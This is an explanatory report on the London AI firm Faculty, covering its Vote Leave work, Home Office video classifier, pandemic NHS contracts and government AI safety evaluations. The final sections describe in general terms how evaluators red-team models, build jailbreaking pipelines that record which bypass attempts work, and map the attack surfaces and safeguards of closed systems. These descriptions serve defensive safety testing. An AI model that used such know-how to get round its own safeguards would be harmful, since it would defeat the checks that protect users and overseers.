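# Faculty AI: the London data science firm, its government contracts and its AI safety evaluations

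## What is Faculty, and what did it do for Vote Leave?

Faculty is a London company that advises organisations on artificial intelligence and builds AI systems for them. Marc Warner, a physicist, has run it since 2014, and the consulting group Accenture has owned it since March 2026. The firm first drew public attention for its work for Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. It then worked for the National Health Service and central government during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since September 2023 it has also tested frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for the British government unit now called the AI Security Institute. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

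### From fellowship to Accenture subsidiary

The firm began as a training scheme. Warner had a doctorate in quantum computing and a research post at Harvard when he came across American programmes that turned science PhDs into commercial data scientists. He set up a British version with two friends, according to Williams's 2021 New Statesman profile, *Without Marc Warner “thousands would be dead”*. Fellows fresh from their doctorates joined client companies on secondment to work on a business problem. Between 5 and 10 per cent of Britain's PhD students in maths, physics and engineering applied each year, and the scheme accepted one applicant in ten. This gave the firm a first look at potential hires. Warner also told Williams that his interest in AI had started with AI safety, through early writing by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, some years before the firm sold any safety work.

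Accounts differ on who founded the firm and when. Williams names Warner, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes, and dates the launch to August 2015. An older version of Wikipedia's *Faculty (company)* lists Daniel Hulme instead of Brookes and adds that Hulme resigned in 2016. Companies House's *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)* dates the incorporation to 3 February 2014, and Companies House's *Marc WARNER* lists him as a director from that day. Companies House's *Se Miao Angie MA* lists Ma as a director too. The lists of founders may differ because Hulme was an early board member and Brookes was a co-founder without a seat at the start, but that is a guess.

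The 2015 date probably marks the start of a trading name. The only earlier legal name on the register is Advanced Skills Initiative Limited, which the company held until 4 February 2019. The register does not list "ASI Data Science", the name used in most coverage of the referendum.

The firm raised outside money in two main rounds. In November 2016 it raised £1.5 million from backers who included the venture capitalist Robin Klein and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has since funded a good deal of AI safety research. In May 2021 the Apax Digital Fund invested £30 million, which brought the total to about £40 million. The firm expected that investment to create 400 jobs, but it had only a little over 400 staff in total when Accenture bought it five years later, so the net increase must have been smaller than expected.

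Accenture agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026. Neither company gave a price that day (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026), and Accenture (2026) gave none when it announced on 16 March that the sale had closed. Press estimates range from over £600 million to over £740 million. The "$1 billion" in some headlines is roughly the higher estimate converted into dollars.

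Accenture's accounts narrow the range a little. Accenture's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, showed $1,857 million spent on acquisitions from the previous September through 28 February. Accenture's next *Form 10-Q* (2026) showed $2,815 million through 31 May. The difference, about $959 million, covers everything Accenture bought in the quarter when the Faculty sale closed. It is a rough ceiling on the price, because it leaves out cash that the acquired companies already held and may leave out retention payments to staff. The same filings show that goodwill, the part of a purchase price above the value of identifiable assets, rose by about $845 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in that quarter and hardly at all elsewhere. Faculty could account for most of that rise, alone or together with another European purchase. These figures are consistent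 with a price of £600 million, but with a full $1 billion only if the headline number included things that the accounts treat separately.

Faculty, which Accenture bought, is mainly a services business. It sells advice on AI strategy and AI safety, designs and builds systems for particular clients, and resells other companies' AI. It does not train frontier models. Its early commercial jobs were modest, such as reducing the number of flyers a company posted to people who would never buy, or the number of sandwiches an airline threw away. Clients usually own the models Faculty builds for them, while the firm keeps the right to reuse certain algorithms and code libraries. In 2020 Warner said the private sector made up about 80 per cent of the business. Faculty also has a software product called Frontier, which is unrelated to frontier AI. It connects a client's data, models and business processes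 to help managers make decisions. Accenture's *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Transcript* (2026) presents the product as part of Faculty's appeal, because software brings in revenue that doesn't depend on billing for people's time.

### What Vote Leave paid for

Vote Leave paid the firm £114,000 for services in the 2016 campaign, under 2 per cent of the campaign's £7 million spending limit. The Canary, a left-wing news site, found five invoices for five pieces of work in the Electoral Commission's database, at least one of them under "advertising". That label is imprecise, because electoral law makes campaigns sort their spending under a short list of headings, and "advertising" can cover the analysis behind an advertisement as well as the advertisement itself. PoliticsHome's *Vote Leave hit with massive fine and police referral* reports that the Commission later found Vote Leave's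 spending return incomplete and inaccurate, so £114,000 is best read as the amount the campaign declared.

Williams reports that the firm's data scientists built political models for the campaign. Such models typically use polling, canvassing and census data to estimate how likely different groups of voters are to support a side or change their minds, so that a campaign can decide where to send its leaflets, volunteers and online advertisements. Neither the models nor any measurement of their performance is public.

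Ben Warner, Marc's brother, is the main personal link. He moved from a physics fellowship at University College London into data science and joined the firm. A biography published by the London School of Economics, LSE's *Ben Warner*, calls him the architect of Vote Leave's data and marketing strategy. It is tempting to go from there to the claim that Faculty designed the strategy, and the evidence doesn't quite reach that far. The Telegraph reported in 2020 that he was working with Dominic Cummings, the campaign's director, before Vote Leave hired the firm. On that account the campaign had its strategist first and bought in his brother's company afterwards, which raises a question about how the firm got the work but also means that the strategy wasn't necessarily the firm's product. (Both brothers later advised the government during the pandemic.)

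The firm's reputation for having swung the referendum comes largely from Cummings. After the vote he published a blog post saying that the campaign had hired physicists to use data and build software, and that this had given it an edge. Williams quotes his claim that physicists and mathematicians "regularly invade other fields" while nobody invades theirs. Carrington (2016) tried the campaign's voter database and reported in *The Vote Leave campaign wasn’t as clever as it thinks it was* that "it wasn't all that".

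Neither Cummings nor Carrington settles whether data science decided the result. Cummings was praising a campaign he had run and people he had picked. Carrington was judging a piece of software, and a mediocre database is compatible with good or bad statistical models. Leave won by about 1.3 million votes. To show that data science made the difference, one would need to know how many votes better targeting moved, and a single referendum provides very little evidence for estimating that. The contract, the payments and the modelling are well supported, but the claim that the work was decisive is an inference, made mostly by Cummings himself.

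### The Cambridge Analytica claims

In May 2017 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that the firm had links to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later became notorious for using data taken from millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' consent. Her evidence was that staff had moved between the companies, which had also hosted events together.

Those connections are real but weak. London had few data science firms in 2016, and a company that began by placing PhDs with employers would tend to have former fellows throughout the industry. Staff moves and shared events don't show that Faculty handled the Facebook data or worked on Cambridge Analytica's campaigns. Later accounts went further than the evidence. The older Wikipedia article describes the firm's "involvement" in the Facebook scandal and presents the 2019 name change as a result. The name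 change did come after the scandal, which may well have been a motive, but the article offers no evidence about why the firm changed its name.

After a parliamentary committee reported on fake news, Cummings wrote in the Spectator that Vote Leave had not used the data at all. He said Facebook had explained to the MPs that the campaign could not have done so. Cummings was not a neutral witness, but on this point he relied on Facebook's account as well as his own word.

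Faculty's work for Vote Leave is often confused with a separate case involving a Canadian company, AggregateIQ. Vote Leave passed some £675,000 to a smaller campaign, BeLeave, which spent it on AggregateIQ's digital advertising. The Electoral Commission found that the two campaigns were working to a common plan, and that Vote Leave had therefore broken the law by exceeding its spending limit by almost £500,000. The sum spent on AggregateIQ through BeLeave was about six times what Vote Leave had paid Faculty.

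Faculty says that it stopped political work in 2019. Cummings's private company was still paying Faculty that year, for work that neither side has explained. Ben Warner ran the Conservative Party's forecasting model for the general election that December, and its forecast came within one seat of the party's actual total. Accounts of that model credit him and his team, so it doesn't contradict Faculty's statement, but it shows why outsiders found it hard to tell the company's work from the brothers' own.

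### The Islamic State video detector

The firm's best-documented early government job was a tool for spotting Islamic State propaganda videos. The Home Office contributed £600,000, according to Bracknell News' *ASI Data Science company behind Government’s terror content blocking tool*, and announced the tool on 13 February 2018. Developers trained the model on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. It analysed a video's sound and pictures to determine whether it was likely to be propaganda. Websites could run it during upload, before anyone had seen the video.

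The tool was intended for small sites. Large companies had already built detectors for their own platforms, and the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, hoped to help companies such as Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reports that Daesh supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them new in the second half of the year. A third of all links to the propaganda spread within an hour of its release, so speed mattered too.

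The Home Office said the tool caught 94 per cent of Daesh videos and, out of one million randomly chosen videos, would send only 50 to a human for checking. The second figure matches the "99.995% accuracy" in the announcement and is most naturally read as a false-alarm rate of 50 per million.

Both numbers sound superb, but neither gives the chance that a flagged video is really propaganda. That depends on how much propaganda there is to find. If a fraction *p* of uploads is propaganda, then the share of flags that are correct is

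0.94*p* ÷ (0.94*p* + 0.00005(1 − *p*)).

The top line is the propaganda the tool catches, and the bottom line is that plus the innocent videos it flags by mistake. For one million uploads, this gives:

| Propaganda among uploads | Real videos flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
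| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 50 | 2% |

If about one upload in 19,000 is propaganda, the tool flags one real propaganda video for each false alarm. The announcement included no estimate of the true share. On a general video site the share could easily be lower, and then most of the videos the tool flagged would not be propaganda.

How much this matters depends on what a site does with the flags. If a person checks each one, watching 60 videos instead of a million is much less work, even if 50 of them turn out to be harmless. If the site blocks flagged videos automatically at upload, the use the Home Office stressed, it would wrongly stop about five lawful videos for every piece of propaganda, assuming one upload in 100,000 is propaganda. The 94 per cent detection rate applies to videos like those in the test, and Wired reported in the week of the launch that Islamic State could easily get round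 the tool. The rate was measured before the group had begun to adapt, so it is probably the best the tool would ever achieve.

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that no company had adopted the firm's video classifier, although the government was offering it free. The classifier worked and had scored well in tests, but fourteen months after the firm delivered it, there was no sign that it had kept any videos offline. The big platforms had their own systems and little reason to switch. A small site would have had to fit the software into its upload process and find someone to review the flags, which may have been more trouble than it was worth.

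### How government departments buy services

British departments can hire a firm like Faculty in three main ways. One is an open competition, in which the department advertises the contract, any company may bid, and officials score the bids against criteria published in advance.

A call-off is quicker. The government first admits suppliers to a purchasing list for a type of work, such as data analysis or cloud software. A department then places a contract with one of them, usually after a short competition among the firms on the list. Some lists let the department choose a supplier directly.

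In a direct award, the department gives the contract to one supplier without competition. The law allows this only in limited circumstances, chiefly when only one supplier can do the job or when an emergency the department could not have foreseen leaves no time for bids. For larger contracts, the department has to publish its justification. A direct award can be lawful, but it lacks the usual evidence that the winner was the best choice, because no other supplier was asked for a price.

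## What did Faculty do in the pandemic, and were its contracts properly awarded?

Faculty's pandemic work began under a contract it had won in open competition. In December 2019 NHSX, a joint unit of the NHS and the Department of Health for digital technology, sought a partner for its AI Lab. Marc Warner (2023) told the Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, that Faculty won the contract in January and signed it on 13 February 2020. On 3 March he met Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, and offered more help. Gould accepted, and Faculty assigned its chief executive, chief technology officer and two directors to work on the virus full time. NHSX gave Faculty a larger contract in April, and two other departments also hired the firm, all without competition, which makes these later awards much harder to defend than the first.

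### The data store

When Faculty started, decision-makers got their numbers on printed slides, which went out of date quickly. Marc Warner remembers slides that put the doubling time of the virus at six to seven days when the data showed two or three. Over three weeks, cases grow eightfold if they double every seven days and 128-fold if they double every three.

The NHS set up the COVID-19 Data Store so that everyone would work from the same figures. Faculty worked on it with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining large data sets. They gathered data from across the health and care system, cleaned and checked it, and sent it to dashboards for officials and the public. Later the store also sent data automatically to the scientists modelling the epidemic.

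A lot of this depended on definitions. If a patient enters intensive care at 11 pm, after the doctors' rounds, a hospital could reasonably count them that day or the next, but anyone comparing two hospitals needs to know which each one chose. Faculty's staff had seen those choices being made. Marc Warner says that for a few weeks they understood NHS data about as well as anyone in the country, and that this was the main reason officials kept asking him to meetings.

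### How the Early Warning System made its forecasts

Faculty's best-known product of the pandemic was the Early Warning System, which forecast Covid admissions and the beds they would require up to three weeks ahead for every NHS trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) in England. *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study Faculty wrote for the technology trade body techUK, lists positive tests, calls to the NHS's 111 helpline, data on people's movements and each trust's past admissions among the inputs.

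The method was Bayesian hierarchical modelling. A single trust's admissions jump around from week to week, so a sudden rise might be the start of a wave or might be chance. A hierarchical model treats neighbouring trusts as related and lets each one's forecast borrow from the others. In the simplest version, if a trust's own admissions are growing at a rate *y* and the regional average is *m*, the model estimates the trust's underlying growth as

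(*t*²*y* + *s*²*m*) ÷ (*t*² + *s*²),

where *s* measures how noisy the trust's own figure is and *t* measures how much trusts in the region really differ.

Suppose that a trust's admissions rose 40 per cent in a week while the region averaged 10 per cent, and that *t* is 10 percentage points. The estimated rise is 16 per cent for a small trust with very noisy figures (*s* = 20) and 34 per cent for a large trust with steadier figures (*s* = 5). These numbers are invented and Faculty's model had many more inputs, but it followed the same principle of relying more on neighbouring trusts when a trust's own data were less reliable.

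The system produced about 500 forecasts a day for 137 trusts. NHS incident directors used them, along with other information, to decide when to move patients between hospitals and where to send ventilators and oxygen. The dashboard also showed how much each input contributed to a forecast, which helped staff choose a response. A rise caused by infections in the community might call for local restrictions, while one caused by infections inside a hospital called for better hygiene there.

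### How good were the forecasts?

The one published accuracy figure is not much use. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* describes the system as "112%" better at predicting admissions than a simpler model, without specifying the measure of error, the forecasting period or the simpler model. The figure may mean that the simpler model's error was 2.12 times as large, in which case Faculty's system cut the error by about 53 per cent. It can't mean a cut of 112 per cent, because an error can't fall below zero. A 53 per cent cut would be a solid improvement over a good rival model, but a fairly ordinary one over a crude rule such as "next week will look like this week".

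There is better evidence that people found the system useful. Around 1,000 people across the NHS used it, and the dashboard let them compare old forecasts with what had happened, so they could notice if the forecasts were poor. Keith Willett, who directed the NHS's Covid response, praised it for giving his team one to two weeks' notice of trouble, though he did so in Faculty's own case study. Faculty (2022) also reports that the company and NHS England shared a health-service industry award.

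Faculty's case study goes further and credits the system with helping to direct supplies "so no hospital has run out" of ventilators or oxygen. The case study gives no indication of how many hospitals would have run out with ordinary planning, which it would need to support that claim.

In April 2021 Faculty (2021) announced a follow-on partnership, won through a tender, to forecast other pressures such as demand in accident and emergency departments. The partnership didn't last, and Marc Warner told the Inquiry that Faculty would no longer work with NHS England's central body, even on the Early Warning System, which he thought a waste.

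### Patient data and the unpublished contracts

The Guardian reported in April 2020 that the government was using confidential patient data in its response to the virus. Faculty replied that the data was anonymous, and said later that year that its work on the project gave it no access to health data.

Taken literally, the later reply is hard to reconcile with Marc Warner's own account of his staff cleaning and checking NHS figures. Most likely, Faculty saw totals, such as admissions per hospital, and not individual patients' records. That fits the firm's description of the Early Warning System, which ran on aggregate data. It fits less well with the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, another NHS project, which Faculty designed and which held scans from individual patients under codes instead of names. Faculty also led a programme that tested AI tools on that database. The reply may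 well be right about the data store, but it shouldn't be taken to describe all of the firm's work for the NHS.

The government withheld its data store contracts until June 2020, releasing them hours before the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove were due to begin court proceedings. According to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020), the contracts originally gave Faculty and Palantir intellectual property rights that let them train their technology and profit from their access to NHS data. Government lawyers said that a later amendment to Faculty's contract had resolved this, but gave no details. Anonymising the data would not resolve the concern, since a company can make money from what it learns from a dataset without identifying anyone in it.

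### The Warner brothers in Number 10

Ben Warner had left Faculty by the time the pandemic began. He says in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023) that he went to work on polling at the consultancy Hanbury Strategy in September 2019 and joined Number 10 on 13 December, the day after the general election. He was a special adviser, a political appointee who works for ministers, and he reported to Dominic Cummings, who had suggested him for the job. He was therefore in Downing Street while Faculty was competing for the AI Lab contract, but NHSX ran that competition, and the overlap doesn't show that he had any part in it.

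Ben Warner attended almost every meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice on the virus, from 13 February 2020 until he left government in May 2021. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decision-making (Hallett, 2025), distinguishes SAGE's participants, experts who debated the science, from its observers, who represented government bodies and spoke only to clarify a point or ask a question. Warner was an observer and estimates that he spoke about ten times.

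That number is a poor measure of his influence, because he mostly dealt with the scientists in private. In early March the brothers noticed that every option the government had modelled would overwhelm the NHS. Marc Warner thinks Ben then phoned Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and asked for scenarios that would keep the burden manageable. Ben Warner doesn't remember the call, but he kept an email in which Ferguson summarised it. At a SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ben Warner and another adviser, David Halpern, exchanged a note that read "We are f*****", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

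Marc Warner recalls attending SAGE once, on 18 March. When critics objected to a contractor's presence, he said his client, the NHS, had asked him to go. He told the Inquiry he went to find out what data people needed. That may be a fair description of his role at the meeting, but it leaves out most of what he did that month. On 7 and 8 March he wrote slides comparing an expected 200,000 or more hospital patients with 100,000 beds, and sent them to Gould and to his own brother. He warned Cummings that there was "no plan". He also sketched an alternative strategy, which Cummings photographed on a whiteboard as the "Actual Plan".

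On 14 March Cummings and Ben Warner told the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, that the existing strategy would overwhelm the NHS and that he should act sooner. Marc Warner was in the room but says he barely spoke. He believes the meeting changed Johnson's mind.

Much of this account rests on the brothers' memories, and it flatters them both. The slides and the Ferguson email support parts of it. If it is broadly right, the head of a private contractor helped to push the government towards lockdown, largely through people he already knew. The advice was probably good, but it is still reasonable to want a clearer record of who was giving it. Influence over the lockdown decision isn't evidence that anyone steered contracts to Faculty.

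### Three contracts without a competition

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, took the closest look at those contracts. Its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) covered more than 8,600 contracts, worth £18.0 billion, that public bodies had awarded by 31 July 2020. The auditors examined 20 in detail, and treated Faculty's three as one of their cases. They chose contracts that appeared risky, often after press stories or complaints, so the sample doesn't show how common problems were across all the contracts.

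The AI Lab contract, which was awarded through competition, is included for comparison. The value given for the business department is the combined £2.9 million minus the other two awards.

| Buyer | Value | Route | Gap in the paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHSX, AI Lab | £930,000 | Open competition | Not one of the three audited |
| NHSX, data store | £2.3 million | Direct award | No reason on file for choosing Faculty |
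| Housing ministry | £400,000 | Direct award | No record of considering conflicts of interest |
| Business department | About £200,000 | Direct award | No record of considering conflicts of interest |

Accounts disagree about whether the housing ministry held a competition. UKAuthority's *Government awards £490m in Covid ICT contracts* reports that the auditors classed all three contracts as direct awards, made through G-Cloud, a government purchasing list. Nobody competed with Faculty for the housing contract, but suppliers do compete for a place on the list, which may be why some people describe the contract as competed.

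The terms allowed Faculty to analyse credit scores, social media and utility bills to help the ministry respond to the virus. This data could show where households were running short of money, but it is much more intrusive than hospital totals. The terms don't show whether Faculty analysed all of it.

G-Cloud lets a department choose a supplier directly, so these awards could be lawful without an emergency. The department must document how it chose, but NHSX had no such document for the largest of the three. NHSX officials replied that the Department of Health had awarded the contract and had assured them that it followed due process. The government also published the award late, on 4 September, five months after work began and well outside the 90-day guideline. Late publication was common at the time, when public bodies published only a quarter of their larger contracts within 90 days.

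### The conflict-of-interest charges

Critics object that Faculty won government work while the brother of its chief executive, Marc Warner, advised the Prime Minister. Warner replies that the NHS work came from an open competition, that the relationship was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy, and that he disclosed it informally as soon as he started. This may all be true, but the competition was for the AI Lab contract and can't justify the £2.3 million award that followed. He formally disclosed the relationship on 1 April, the day the £2.3 million contract began and more than two weeks after the meeting with Johnson.

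Lord Agnew, a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, owned £90,000 of Faculty's shares. His responsibilities included government digital services and support for pandemic purchasing. He had declared the shares, and in late summer 2020 he put them in a blind trust, giving up control but keeping the right to any profit. The auditors found no evidence that he had taken part in the awards. Their finding is credible because contracts of this kind and size did not go to the Cabinet Office or the Treasury for review.

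Spotlight on Corruption's *Government must get a grip on conflicts of interest in public procurement* makes a better criticism, of the officials rather than Agnew. Of the three buyers, only NHSX had a record of checking for conflicts, and it concluded that there were none. Agnew's shareholding was already on the public register, and the campaign group had pointed it out in April. Officials could reasonably have decided that the shares didn't matter, but their check can't have been very thorough, because it didn't even list the shares as a potential conflict.

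A Faculty executive also sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, when the centre hired Faculty. The firm said he had recused himself, which is the normal remedy for a conflict of interest. Minutes showing when he left the discussion would largely settle whether he did so properly.

The remaining charge concerns the £260,000 that Cummings's private company paid Faculty in 2018 and 2019. The payments show that the Prime Minister's most powerful adviser had recently been a Faculty customer, as well as having hired the firm for Vote Leave. They don't suggest that Faculty was paying him for influence, since the money went to Faculty. Faculty generally answered such complaints by saying that it followed the government's purchasing procedures and good practice on conflicts of interest.

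### What the auditors' finding on ministers covers

In November 2020 the National Audit Office concluded that ministers had properly declared their interests in the cases it examined where they had potential conflicts. It found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management". These findings almost fully answer the concerns about Agnew's potential conflict of interest.

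It doesn't address the other charges. Cummings and Ben Warner were advisers, not ministers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was not a buyer in any of the three audited contracts, and the payments from Cummings's company were not public spending. The National Audit Office also did not assess whether the contracts were good value. Its press notice for the investigation, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, confirms that two of Faculty's three buyers had failed to document any consideration of conflicts of interest. Without those records, auditors could easily have missed informal influence, if there was any.

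The Inquiry's procurement report of July 2026 doesn't fill the gap. MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026) reports that the Inquiry found no evidence of corruption by ministers and officials, but did find unfairness in the "high-priority" lanes for buying equipment. Faculty sold data services, and G-Cloud had no such lane. The fairest verdict on the three contracts is that the buyers used a lawful route but kept poor records, and that nobody has produced evidence of favouritism, though better records might have ruled it out.

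### How the government business grew

By July 2020 journalists had counted at least £3 million in government contracts for Faculty since early 2018. This was an undercount, because the four pandemic-era contracts in the table alone total about £3.8 million. The government did not publish the £2.3 million award until September, and if the journalists' total left it out, the true figure was above £5 million.

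By January 2025 the reported total was at least £26.6 million. Even with the higher 2020 figure as the starting point, Faculty's government business more than doubled, from about £2 million a year before July 2020 to almost £5 million a year afterwards. In some years of the later period, the firm was also testing AI models for the government.

In August 2025 Faculty also won a £1.5 million call-off contract for "AI Proof of Concept Services to Support EU Reset", according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for contract notices. The reset is the government's attempt to build closer relations with the European Union. Faculty, which once modelled voters for the Vote Leave campaign, now has a small part in that work.

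In September the Home Office hired Faculty to help build its central AI infrastructure. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a maximum of about £3 million for the first year and £6 million with optional extensions, but an award value of only £600,000, and does not explain the gap. The two 2025 contracts add £2.1 million to Faculty's total if we count award values, or £7.5 million if we count the most that the departments could spend.

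## What has Faculty tested for the Taskforce, AISI and AI companies?

AI safety has been a small part of Faculty's government business. Its three published contracts with the Frontier AI Taskforce and AISI, awarded between September 2023 and October 2024, were worth £1.84 million in total. That is about 7 per cent of the £26.6 million or more in government work reported by January 2025. Faculty also began testing models for Anthropic and for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The results of Faculty's work are much harder to find than the amounts the government paid for it.

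### How testers examine a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Ilott and Leung describe three methods that AISI combines in *Our First Year*. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to measure its abilities quickly. In red teaming, experts on a particular threat act as someone who wants to misuse the model, adapting their approach to its answers. In uplift studies, as in clinical trials, researchers compare two groups: people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without. The comparison group matters because a model that correctly answers a dangerous question adds little if a web search would have found the same answer.

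Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets round these defences. Evaluators test a model with its safeguards on to see what an ordinary user could get from it, and with them off to see what would be available if they failed.

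Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, wanted people outside the AI companies to design these tests. In its first progress report in September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce argued for a "neutral third party" so that the companies would not be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived that June, the department employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. By the end of October the team had 150 years of combined experience, according to Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. But the unit was only 18 weeks old and had promised to show results at an international AI Safety Summit days later.

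The argument that AI companies shouldn't mark their own homework is a good reason for someone else to run the tests. But the government probably hired contractors, instead of doing everything itself, because it was short of staff.

### Can a model help a novice do harm?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, agreed its first contract with Faculty on 5 September 2023, for £487,325. The award notice, DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), describes the work only as linked to "a unique capability Faculty have". According to the government's October announcement, reported in IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023), Faculty was to find out how far language models could improve the abilities of a novice "bad actor", and how future systems might increase the risk.

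Novices are a sensible group to study because an expert who wants to cause harm may not need a chatbot. Much of the danger would come from a model that lets many more people do what only experts could do before. The second half of the question, about future systems, is harder. Researchers can extrapolate from older and newer models, but a model might improve steadily on each step of a task and still be useless to a novice until it can complete the last one. The notice doesn't specify how Faculty was to approach either half.

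DSIT awarded the contract directly, saying that for technical reasons only Faculty could supply the service. That justification is valid only if the buyer hasn't written the requirement so narrowly that it excludes everyone else. The notice doesn't identify the capability, so nobody outside the department can check the claim. It also lists price as the award criterion, which means little with a single bid.

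The Taskforce also hired Trail of Bits to study AI and cybersecurity, and Gryphon Scientific to study how language models could speed up the life sciences. This doesn't prove that another firm could have done Faculty's job. But Faculty's contract came eight weeks before the summit, and it seems at least as likely that DSIT was short of time as that Britain had only one capable supplier.

In the notice, DSIT ticked a box stating that the purchase fell outside the procurement regulations, then cited them to justify it. It ticked the same box in later notices for other AISI suppliers, so this looks like office habit and probably doesn't matter.

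The Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations for the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Faculty's research would fit under misuse. The Taskforce's second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) lists Faculty as one of 11 partner organisations but doesn't attribute any finding to it.

### A million pounds for three months' research

The Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, and Faculty's next contract was more than twice as large. DSIT paid £1,054,475 for work from 11 January to 11 April 2024, again by direct award (DSIT, 2024). This time the notice gives no reason for skipping a competition. It lists four areas of research: "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing."

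Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. A model that refuses a harmful request in writing may not recognise the same request in an image or a recording. A jailbreaking pipeline presumably generates attempts to get past a model's safeguards, runs them and records which ones work. AISI would want one because developers change their models often, and repeating the tests by hand would be slow.

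Spear-phishing is fraud using a message written for one particular victim. Researching and writing such a message takes a criminal more time than producing a generic phishing email, so the obvious question is whether a model removes the need for that extra time. "Bio data obfuscation" is the hardest phrase to interpret. It could mean hiding dangerous biological data from models, or testing whether a model still recognises such data in disguise, and it is unclear from the notice which one AISI bought.

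The notice classes the contract as "works", the category for construction, and gives New Year's Day as both the closing date and the award date. These errors are small, but with the missing justification they make this the weakest of Faculty's AISI awards on paper. The summit was over by January, so the rush of the previous autumn is a poorer excuse.

### Mapping the safeguards of closed models

DSIT awarded Faculty its next contract, which concerned defences, on 16 October 2024 for £298,630 (DSIT, 2024). The work ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT placed the contract through a government purchasing list for AI services. Bids closed a month before the award, which suggests a competition, though the notice doesn't include the number of bidders.

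AISI wanted a survey of selected closed-source systems, meaning models that people can use but whose developers keep the underlying files private. Faculty was to map three things for each system:

- the attack surface, which is every point where an outsider can put something into the system
- the attack vectors, which are the routes an attacker might take from those points to a harmful result
- the safeguards that stand in the way

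A chat assistant's attack surface, for example, might include typed messages, uploaded files and any web pages the model reads. A strong filter on typed messages wouldn't help much if the developer had forgotten about files. AISI planned to use the survey to build threat models, which describe who might attack a system, how, and what they could gain. Its safeguards team would use these to decide which weaknesses to test first.

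DSIT's published order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), confirms the dates and charges, allows no expenses and names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. It refers to a separate specification for the deliverables and the timetable of progress reports, so it doesn't identify the AI systems in the survey or show whether their developers cooperated. Cooperation matters because a tester without inside help has to infer a filter's existence from how the system behaves, and can easily mistake a model's own refusal for the effect of a filter.

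The notice also gives a value range of £298,000 to £900,000. The lower figure is the award rounded down. The upper figure may have allowed for an extension, but the notice includes no explanation of it.

Direct awards account for about 84 per cent of the £1.84 million. If AISI had spent the full £900,000 on the survey, the total would be £2.44 million and direct awards would account for 63 per cent of it.

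### How AISI bought from other suppliers

AISI's contracts with other suppliers show that competition was possible for this kind of work, at least from the middle of 2024.

| Supplier and start or award date | Work | Value | Route | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, September 2023 | Help that models give novices | £487,325 | Direct award | 1 |
| Faculty, January 2024 | Four research areas | £1,054,475 | Direct award | Not listed |
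| Deloitte, July 2024 | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off | 4 |
| Pattern Labs, September 2024 | Attacks on models, and defences | About £460,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Faculty, November 2024 | Survey of safeguards | £298,630 | Call-off | Not listed |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2025 | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £2.5 million, up to £5 million | Call-off | 18 |

DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes Deloitte's job as building automated tests of what language models know and can do in chemistry and biology. Four suppliers bid for it. Less than three months earlier, Faculty had finished a contract, awarded without competition, that included biology. It is hard to believe that nobody else could have bid for any of Faculty's four areas in January, although the two jobs weren't the same and some of the four bidders may have entered the field only recently.

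Pattern Labs, a security company, had the job closest to Faculty's. PublicTechnology reports that it was to supply new attacks on frontier models and defences against them, and to meet an AISI researcher every week. Its contract, which also served AISI's safeguards researchers, began eight weeks before Faculty's survey. The two jobs complemented each other reasonably well, since Faculty described the defences of existing products while Pattern Labs developed and tested new attacks. The Pattern Labs contract also gives much more detail than Faculty's, setting out a month of planning followed by a steady supply of code, data and reports.

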